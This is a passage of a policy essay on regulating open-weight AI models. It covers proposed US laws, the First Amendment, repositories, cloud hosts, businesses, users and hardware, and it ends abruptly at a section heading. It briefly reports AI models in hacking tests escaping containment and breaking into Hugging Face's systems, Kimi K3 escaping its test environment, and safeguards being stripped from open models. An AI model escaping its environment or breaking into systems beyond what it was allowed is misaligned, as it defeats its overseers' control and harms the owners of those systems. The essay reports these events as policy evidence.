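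Sanctions on the developer are a weak way to control published weights. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The list does not stop anyone from downloading what those companies publish. The United States added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 seventeen months later.

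### The proposals of 2026

The government already reviews some models before release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. In practice the reviews may not be very voluntary, since *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as in effect requiring approval before release. It also reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

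The reviews leave out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, like other developers, and that a model that fails the review should not be available.

A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). It was unveiled after OpenAI disclosed in July that models in one of its hacking tests had escaped and broken into Hugging Face's systems. To control an open-weight model, officials would have to use that power before the weights are published.

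Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill by September. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

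The senators had published no text at that point, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The bill would have covered only the most advanced models, and the American companies said to have them were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, none of which publishes the weights of its best models. It would therefore have had little effect on open-weight models unless an open-weight developer caught up.

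In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not a ban on open weights. It also wants tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. Quartz (2026) reported that less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt from the tests. Amodei said developers should test for biological risks, among others, before release. He worries that capable models may be able to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years even in the best case.

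The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was milder than this may suggest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is hard to show for a model nobody has used yet. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

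The strongest proposal so far is the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs's office announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would create civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and would let states adopt stricter rules. The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

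Hashim and colleagues compare it with two other bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test | How the government could stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September | Unsettled | Block a model it judges unsafe; the company can sue | Overridden |
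| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators without a licence | Prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Some overridden |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Withhold approval, which every covered release needs | Stronger ones survive |
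| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, with no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to a true permission rule because a release can't go ahead until an official approves it, whereas Anthropic's draft allows the release unless an official intervenes. This difference could mean perhaps a few weeks of exposure for a hosted model, but for published weights the exposure is permanent.

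Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not do so until July 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt the publication of a model but would have no evaluators inside the company to advise doing so. Any warning about an open-weight model has to arrive before the weights are uploaded, and there may not be much time. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

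The draft would also require tests before a company uses a model internally, which would help with open weights by letting officials examine models earlier. None of these proposals is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has formal backing from both parties.

### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a law that requires permission to publish something must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it occurs. It is an open question whether model weights, which can be a file of several hundred billion numbers, count as speech, and discussions of it usually start with two cases about encryption.

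Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student in Berkeley, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein* that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court then withdrew the opinion to hear the case again, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A year later, in *Junger*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government could still regulate what the code does if it had a good enough reason.

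Weights are harder to call speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine and no one reads them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on sharing dangerous weights targets what they do, not what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code. In 2001, for instance, an appeals court agreed that code for breaking DVD copy protection was speech but upheld an order against posting it.

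An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are made from expression and produce it, so courts should treat them as "pure speech". The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly designed rule. Preventing a pandemic would surely count as a compelling interest, but it would be difficult to show that the rule covered only the models that could cause one.

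Rozenshtein's side seems right about the weights themselves, but its argument weakens as a rule covers more than weights. Research papers are plainly speech, and a law requiring permission to explain how a model was trained would be very hard to defend. A permission rule can prevent the release of a particular file, but it can't keep the methods secret.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that, because it is unclear whether weights are speech, lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965 in a case about film censorship. It required censors to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to stop a film, and prove their case there. Applied to weights, these protections would mean clear criteria, a short deadline and a judge who presumes that publication is allowed.

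Anthropic's leaked draft came closest to that approach, since it put the burden on the government in court. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is further from it and more likely to face a challenge. Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by allowing a short mandatory delay for testing and requiring officials to go to court to extend it. Officials would still have to allow a model's release if the government couldn't prove its case, no matter how uneasy the evaluators were.

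### What openness is worth

Companies that use open-weight models defended them on 24 July 2026 in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI joined later. Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying to train one, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. On safety, they argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many researchers can examine an open model and repair its weaknesses. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but opposed a ban because defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

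Mishcon de Reya says lawyers and investigators use open-weight models on privileged or classified material that can't leave the building. It says security testers who have permission to attack a client's system also use them, because hosted models often refuse to help. The firm also points to the Hugging Face break-in, which closed models carried out while their developer had reduced their safeguards for a test. The defenders were using commercial models with their safeguards still in place.

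That incident is good evidence that closed models need testing too. It is weaker evidence for publishing dangerous models, since OpenAI could at least find and stop its own system. Amodei accepted that open models widen access and competition, but rejected the claim that they necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). The letter's safety argument works best for flaws that someone can find and fix quickly, such as software bugs that a company can patch within days. Protecting a population against a new virus takes longer.

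Critics also suspect the motives of companies that sell closed models. David Sacks and others warned that scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture, in which the largest companies get rules that keep out competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes both labs lobbying on the issue). Exempting smaller models addresses part of this concern. Mishcon de Reya calls the exemption the right structure, but thinks AI labs should not set the thresholds alone. The cost of testing could still keep out a small team whose model performs well enough to be covered, unless the government pays for the tests.

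### Marginal risk

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on whether to restrict open weights, which Biden's executive order had requested. The agency assessed marginal risk, the additional danger from publishing a model's weights compared with what people could already do using closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

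Decisions about a single model should be based on marginal risk, so H in the inequality above should include only harm that would not have happened otherwise. If Kimi K2.7 could already write the exploit that led to the order against Fable, as Anthropic found, then another open-weight model with the same ability adds little danger.

The idea causes trouble when a regulator applies it to a series of releases. If each new open-weight model is slightly better at designing pathogens than the last, the regulator might approve each one because the increase is small. After ten releases the total increase may be large, although no single decision looked wrong. Each approval also raises the baseline for the next. To deal with this, a regulator could also measure every model against a fixed danger line and refuse the first one that crosses it, because refusing similar models achieves much less once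 one is public.

The evidence has also changed since 2024. According to Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel's *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. Those models were hosted, but open-weight models have since followed some months behind, so the 2024 finding is a poor guide to the models that developers will publish in 2027.

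### Publishers in other countries

The most practical objection to an American permission rule is that it would not bind the mostly Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. Sharma reports that Kimi K3 is within one generation of the best American models on independent measures. She compares China's approach to Huawei's earlier telecoms strategy: a company gives away the weights, sells products around them and profits from the resulting dependence. If American developers had to wait for permission and Chinese ones did not, more users might switch to Chinese models.

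*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes applying the same mandatory safety tests to Chinese models as to any others. The tests would be fair to American developers, but they couldn't prevent publication in China. At most, the US government could keep American businesses from offering a model that failed.

A rule that covers only American companies still has some value as long as they have the most capable models. It would keep a dangerous ability out of public circulation until someone elsewhere reproduced it, much as chip controls delay foreign training runs. The delay might be only months. The rule would not help with an ability that a Chinese open-weight model already had.

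Only the Chinese government can require Chinese developers to get permission before publishing weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public inside China, so they do not require developers to get permission before posting weights for foreigners. The government could also use its list of technologies that need an export licence, to which it added recommendation algorithms in 2020 during the dispute over the sale of TikTok. Uren wrote on 24 July 2026 that Beijing was apparently considering restrictions on exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 three days later.

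The two governments have not announced any agreement on the subject. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account committed both countries to keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China might restrict publication for its own reasons, such as a wish to keep its best models from rivals or concern about what its citizens could do with them. That would affect the supply of strong open-weight models more than any of the bills in Washington would.

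## Rules for repositories, cloud hosts, businesses and users

The strongest open-weight models come from companies that no American permission rule would bind. Once those companies publish the weights, U.S. officials can only deal with whoever handles them next: repositories, cloud hosts, businesses that build on the model, and users. Each of these can turn people away, but each sees only part of what happens to a model, and the people they refuse can usually go elsewhere.

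### Repositories

A repository can delete a model, make people apply for access to it, or close the uploader's account. Its operators can see which account posted the file, how the uploader described it and roughly how often people download it, but not what anyone does with the model afterwards.

In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale examined how Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and the image-model site Civitai handle harmful uploads. They consider moderating models one of the hardest problems any online platform has faced. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but a model is a file of numbers whose output depends on what users ask for. The same file can be a general tool and also store material from its training data. The sites therefore rely on licence terms, limits on access, automated checks and public discussion of their policies.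 Gorwa and Veale found these measures useful but limited.

Repositories do sometimes remove models. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher posted a language model on Hugging Face that he had trained on more than three years of messages from a notoriously racist section of the forum 4chan. Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies continued to circulate elsewhere.

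Sometimes the publisher removes the model. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a very popular image generator, without explaining why. Programs that downloaded the model from that page stopped working. Within days other users had posted a copy on Hugging Face, and developers changed the address in their software. The original licence allowed reposting, so Hugging Face had no obvious reason to object.

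Payment companies can also put pressure on a repository. Civitai became a centre for small add-on models that make an image generator imitate a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 such models available for download, with almost 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of these models, 96% targeted women. Making one takes as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on an ordinary computer.

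In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. It lost its card processor that month anyway, because it still allowed explicit images. By July, according to the news site 404 Media, people had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban still made the models harder to find and stopped Civitai from profiting from them. But payment companies cannot put the same pressure on a repository that does not need their services, and a file-sharing network has no income to cut off.

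The number of uploads is another obstacle. In *Two Loops*, a paper on China's open-source strategy, Luong (2026) found that developers had posted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face. A moderator who spent ten minutes on each would need about nine years of full-time work. Reviewing all 2.96 million public models on the site at that rate would take more than 270 years. Software can find exact copies of a banned file by computing a fingerprint for each upload, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Comparing the weights themselves would catch lightly altered copies but would take more computing.

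The law gives repositories little guidance about most model files. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but must act quickly once it finds out. This rule works for a stolen file or a model whose only purpose is criminal. A general model that somebody could misuse is not illegal, so the repository has to decide for itself how to respond to a complaint about one.

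### Cloud hosts and the liability order

A cloud host has more control than a repository because it can stop a model from running as well as prevent new copies. A company that only rents out machines sees much less. Rules about computing power, rather than rules about individual models, govern what it can learn about its customers and whether it should have to ask.

American officials have considered making hosts responsible for the Chinese models they offer. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a news story based on reporting by Axios, described a proposed executive order that would have required US companies hosting these models to guarantee their security and accept liability if somebody later compromised the system. Commerce Department officials had also circulated draft rules that would have used supply-chain security powers against Chinese open models. Neither went ahead, because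 other officials feared the effect on innovation.

By 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, several opponents of stricter controls had left the administration, and officials concerned with national security had gained influence. They still preferred to discourage the use of Chinese models through government purchasing, threats of sanctions and security warnings, an approach one source called "slower and more durable" than a ban. But in late August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House was considering a ban, despite protests from Nvidia and other companies.

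The dropped order would have been hard on hosts. A host can secure its own machines and keep the model from contacting the outside world, but no test can rule out hidden behaviour in the weights. A customer who used 10 billion tokens a year at $5 per million, a high price for most open-weight models, would bring in $50,000 a year in revenue. IBM put the average cost of a data breach in 2025 at $4.44 million, so one average breach would cancel out almost ninety years of that revenue. Most hosts would probably have stopped offering Chinese models, whatever their actual risk.

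Rather than switch to American models, some of their customers would have rented machines and run the weights themselves, and others would have gone to providers abroad, including the Chinese developers. Airbnb told Reuters in November that it uses a limited number of Chinese models and runs them only through approved American providers, which keeps its data separate. An order that drove American hosts out of the business could have made such a company's data less safe.

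A lighter rule might avoid this. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the Commerce Department set best practices for cloud providers to test the security of models from developers they don't trust. It also wanted the department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release. A host could then show that it had taken reasonable care without being liable to every customer for every fault. The tests would still miss some dangers, but the host would have a reason to look for them.

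Rules for hosts are also easier to defend in court. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, explained that if the US government used its main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to ban people from downloading a free file, the ban would run into the law's exemption for informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects rules aimed at services and transactions to do better in court. The Commerce Department used this approach in 2024, when it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States.

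### The Kimi K3 licence

A developer can place its own conditions on hosts. Moonshot's licence for the published weights of Kimi K3 requires large companies that resell access to the model to negotiate terms with Moonshot. The earlier Kimi K2 licence required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name prominently.

A clause of this kind works best against the companies that governments can also reach most easily. A large cloud provider has lawyers, assets and a reputation, and Moonshot can check its public catalogue to see whether it sells the model. A private user can ignore the licence with little risk, as can a small host in a country where Moonshot is unlikely to sue. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, though a large company would probably rather negotiate than test the question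 in court.

The clause is relevant to a dispute about why Chinese companies give models away. Stout argued on 23 July that accusing them of selling below cost to destroy competitors is nearly self-defeating, because a company that gives its weights away has no obvious way to recover the money later. On 27 July, Moonshot published K3 with the clause, which lets it charge the largest resellers. This shows one way to recover the cost, but it doesn't prove a plan to drive out competitors, since any company has to earn money eventually.

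The two Republican committee chairmen who investigated Chinese models in 2026 wrote in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that the period of collecting revenue had begun and that customers would find the models costly to depend on. They added that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A licence that requires negotiation could help it do so, because Moonshot could refuse an American reseller at the government's request. The reseller would still have the weights, but would break the licence if it kept selling access. Z.ai gave up that option with GLM-5.2, whose MIT licence lets anyone sell access without asking.

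### Businesses that build on a model

A business chooses which model to put in its product, so it can refuse any of them. It can also see what the model does in its own systems, which the repository can't do and the developer usually can't. However, it may not know where the model came from, especially if it bought finished software from someone else.

The House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began their investigation in April 2026 with letters to companies including Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. They also examined Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash, and published their findings on 20 November. The three companies used Chinese models for tasks such as customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. The chairmen concluded that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and good enough, and that no American open-weight model competed with them on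 both price and performance.

The chairmen's main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment small American phone companies bought for years because it was affordable and worked. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be a worse problem, because a company can download one, adapt it and build it into another product under a new name. A renamed model inside someone else's software is much harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a mast.

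The comparison has limits. Replacing a model often means changing an address in a program and testing the result, which takes far less time than sending engineers up thousands of masts. The chairmen say it can still take months if a company has built a lot around one model. A model running on an American company's isolated server also does not send data to China by itself. The worry there is how the model behaves, such as whether it writes insecure code in certain situations, and ordinary tests may not reveal this.

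The report makes twelve recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). One would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Another calls for an AI bill of materials, a list of a product's components that would let a buyer find out which AI models it uses. The recommendations are not binding unless Congress or an agency adopts them.

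In a 2025 report, the House Select Committee on China had already suggested barring both agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. That June, Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. According to MeriTalk, the act would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies linked to foreign adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office approved. By then, some agencies and several states had banned DeepSeek on government devices.

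A purchasing rule has advantages over a ban on a model. Because the government is only deciding what to pay for, it does not have to prove that the model is illegal or dangerous, and it avoids most of the argument about whether weights are speech. Federal agencies spend around $750 billion a year on contracts, so many large companies would comply. A contractor that falsely certified its compliance could lose the contract and face a fraud case.

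The reach of a federal procurement rule against Chinese models would depend on its wording. A 2018 law forbade agencies to contract with companies that used Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial part of any of their systems, even if they did not supply it to the government. A similar rule for Chinese models would make Airbnb choose between federal business and using Qwen to answer its customers. A rule covering only work done under federal contracts would let a contractor use an American model for the government and a Chinese one for everybody else, provided it kept them apart.

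The Treasury Department and the White House science office had also considered requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites which Chinese AI models they use, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post from 18 November 2026. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Officials had until then stopped short of punishing any Chinese AI company.

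Disclosure would cost little and would help customers who care where a model comes from. It would probably affect well-known consumer brands most and hardly affect software suppliers the public doesn't know. A company can disclose only what it knows, so the rule would work much better with a bill of materials.

Another way to reduce the use of Chinese models is to offer businesses something better. In their press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the chairmen said they had also asked whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation from September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In China's state-run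 Global Times, Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026) quoted experts who predicted that restrictions would expose weaknesses in the American industry without stopping China's progress. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this view, but the chairmen also admit the weakness.

### Companies that modify a model

A company that modifies a published model may create something its original developer never tested. The European Commission's guidelines make that company responsible for the result, as the provider of a new general-purpose model, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

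For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting what it changed and the training data it added. The first developer remains responsible for the rest. If the original model poses a systemic risk, the new provider takes on the duties for a systemic-risk model, including notifying the Commission.

Very few companies will use enough compute to cross the one-third threshold when they modify a large model. A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for a systemic-risk model trained from scratch. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify.

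Some companies that modify a model do cross the EU's line, which is a third of the compute used to train the original. In March 2026 Anysphere introduced a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company confirmed this after a user found Kimi's name in the software. Lee Robinson of Anysphere said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model. On that figure, Anysphere's own training used about three times as much compute as the base, or about nine times the EU's line. An EU buyer could then expect documentation from both Anysphere and Moonshot.

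The rule misses the modifications that worry safety researchers most. The Financial Times journalists who removed the safeguards from the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 took less than ten minutes and used no special hardware. Even an H100 running at its peak speed would have done only about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time. Training the model took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the journalists used less than one part in three million of the compute that would have made them responsible. Three companies could also each add 30% of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them reaching the threshold.

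A much lower threshold would catch too many harmless projects. It makes more sense to judge dangerous modifications by what the person changed and why, as criminal law already does.

### Users

Some offences apply whatever tool the offender used. In Britain it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, and since 1994 the law has covered images that merely look like photographs. Prosecutors don't have to show which model produced a picture, whether its developer published the weights or whether someone removed its safeguards.

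Police have enforced this law against people who used AI. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. He had used a 3D-modelling program with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, some of them on commission. Police caught him after he offered to make a new character for an undercover officer for £80. He was also convicted of other offences, including encouraging other people to rape children, so the 18-year sentence was not for the images alone.

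Courts can also restrict which tools an offender uses. Earlier that year another court banned Anthony Dover, who had made more than 1,000 indecent images of children, from using AI image generators for five years without police permission. Unlike a rule about repositories, the order applies wherever he gets the model, but the police have to find out if he breaks it.

In February 2025 the British government proposed, in its Crime and Policing Bill, to make it an offence to possess, make or distribute an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. An ordinary image generator would not qualify, because nobody made it for that purpose, but a version fine-tuned on abuse images would. Prosecutors could therefore act against a person who had the altered model before finding any images. Existing law also made it risky for developers and charities to test whether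 ordinary models could produce such images, so in November 2025 the government proposed an exemption for authorised testers.

In February 2025, Europol coordinated an operation in 19 countries against customers of a Danish man who made AI abuse images and distributed them through his website. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people. The customers had made a small online payment for a password, which left a trail for investigators. Someone who makes images on a home computer and never shares them leaves much less evidence. Europol also complained that some countries had no law covering images made entirely by AI.

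The amount of AI-generated child sexual abuse material is growing much faster than the number of prosecutions. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Arrests punish some offenders and probably deter others, but they have not stopped the tools from spreading.

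### Who a ban would stop

If some models are too dangerous for anybody to use, a government could apply a single ban to repositories, cloud hosts, businesses and users. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued for this in Tech Policy Press in August 2026. His ban would cover only models that fail a safety review.

Critics usually reply that such a ban can't work. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argued that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers while bad actors downloaded the model abroad. MacCarthy answers that most people would need Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them. American law can reach all of those companies, so the banned model would survive only where people trade stolen credit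 cards. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about how people use AI at work, has likewise argued that a ban would restrict most lawful use.

MacCarthy compares the objection to the slogan that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them. Gun laws have saved lives in many countries even though some criminals still get guns. But somebody has to make and smuggle each gun. Child abuse images, his other example, are closer to model weights because anyone can copy them for free. Police have never eliminated them, but the ban keeps them off ordinary websites and makes possession an offence.

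MacCarthy and Peng are mostly thinking of different harms. Some harm comes from ordinary use of a faulty model. Kimi K3, for instance, escaped from the researchers' test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. If the danger is that agents running in thousands of businesses might do something similar, a ban that gets those businesses to stop using the model removes most of the danger, even if a few people keep using it secretly.

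If one group in a thousand wants to cause a disaster and is willing to break the law, a ban that 99% of users obey may leave nearly all of the risk of a deliberate attack in place. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could write complete software exploits by itself, at about the level of a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House chairmen wrote that removing the Z.ai model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars. They also described attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on American hosts would not have stopped that attacker from using a Chinese host.

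Criminals who are neither careful nor well equipped fall between these extremes. A fraudster who has to find a 1.5-terabyte file on an obscure site and set up several expensive machines may give up or settle for a weaker model. A ban would probably stop many of these people, though nobody has measured how many. Its burden would fall on the security testers, lawyers and small companies that now lawfully rely on open models.

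MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach hosts and customers abroad. He proposes cooperating with China on a few narrow dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wants the United States to require every model sold in the American market to pass its safety tests. Chinese companies that want American customers would then have a reason to comply. That incentive would be weaker for a company that gives its weights away and earns little in the United States, though licences like Kimi K3's may change that.

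### Regulating use instead of models

Other writers think rules about particular models are a mistake. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, made this argument in 2024 when he opposed California's SB 1047. He compared AI models to electric motors, a technology that becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would stop making motors or make them too small to be useful. He wants lawmakers to regulate harmful applications, such as the bomb, instead of the underlying technology.

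Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, gave a related reason in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). Whether a persuasive email is honest marketing or an attempt to steal a password depends on who sends it, to whom and why, and a model asked to write it usually lacks that information. They therefore think the better defences are outside the model, such as the filters that email services already use to catch fraud, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

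People who hold this view also worry about concentrated power. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in 2023 that strict licensing would restrict the strongest models to governments and a few companies, while everyone else got limited versions. He thought this would be more dangerous than wide access, because people could no longer use the same technology to defend themselves.

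Stout also argues from economics that the law should put the duty to prevent harm on whoever can do so most cheaply. For much misuse, he thinks that is the company providing access to a model, because it can see new accounts, payments, attempts to hide a location and unusual patterns of requests long before a regulator could. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of evading detection to obtain outputs from Anthropic's Fable and training Kimi K3 on them. Stout answered that, if so, the fault lay in the security of Anthropic's service, and that restricting open models would protect American companies from the consequences of their own weak security.

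He also considers open models part of the defence. Billions of devices need protection from hackers, and not all their owners can pay $200 a month for the best hosted model. A local model that anyone can inspect could check messages for fraud and logs for signs of a break-in. The US defence research agency DARPA released the bug-finding systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source partly for this reason.

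This argument is strong for most uses of AI. Fraud, discrimination and harassment are already illegal, investigators can usually find a victim, and each offence does limited damage. Regulators can also write rules for hospitals or banks without knowing which models will exist in five years. But Stout's argument about providers barely applies to someone who runs the weights alone, because only that user can see what the model is doing, and they may be the one causing the harm.

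Punishment after the event is also a poor defence against rare disasters. A person who deliberately starts an epidemic can't pay for the damage, and a long prison sentence won't deter someone who expects to die in the epidemic. Advocates of regulating use can reply that an attacker with a model still needs DNA, equipment and skill to make a virus. Many companies that make DNA to order already screen their customers and the sequences they ask for. This screening works whichever model the attacker used, provided every supplier does it, but it doesn't protect against attacks on software, which need only a computer.

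## How much hardware it takes to run a published model

A laptop can run a small published model privately, but the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 need a server that costs about $450,000 to buy or around $55 an hour to rent.

A machine running a published model has to hold all of the model's weights in fast memory and do the arithmetic for each token. Both requirements grow with the size of the model, but for the largest models, memory is by far the harder one to meet.

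### Memory and arithmetic

The memory a model needs is roughly

memory ≈ number of weights × bytes per weight + working space

The working space holds intermediate results for conversations in progress, so it grows with the number of users and the length of their texts.

The arithmetic is

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × number of weights used for that token

because the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total.

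The memory and arithmetic formulas use the same number of weights unless the model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which case the two numbers can differ greatly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly all of them in blocks called experts. Almost every layer has 896 experts, and a small routing step picks 16 of them for each token. The choice changes from token to token, so the machine has to keep all 896 in memory. K3's memory requirement therefore depends on all 2.8 trillion weights, while its arithmetic depends on only 104 billion.

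### Fitting Kimi K3 into one server

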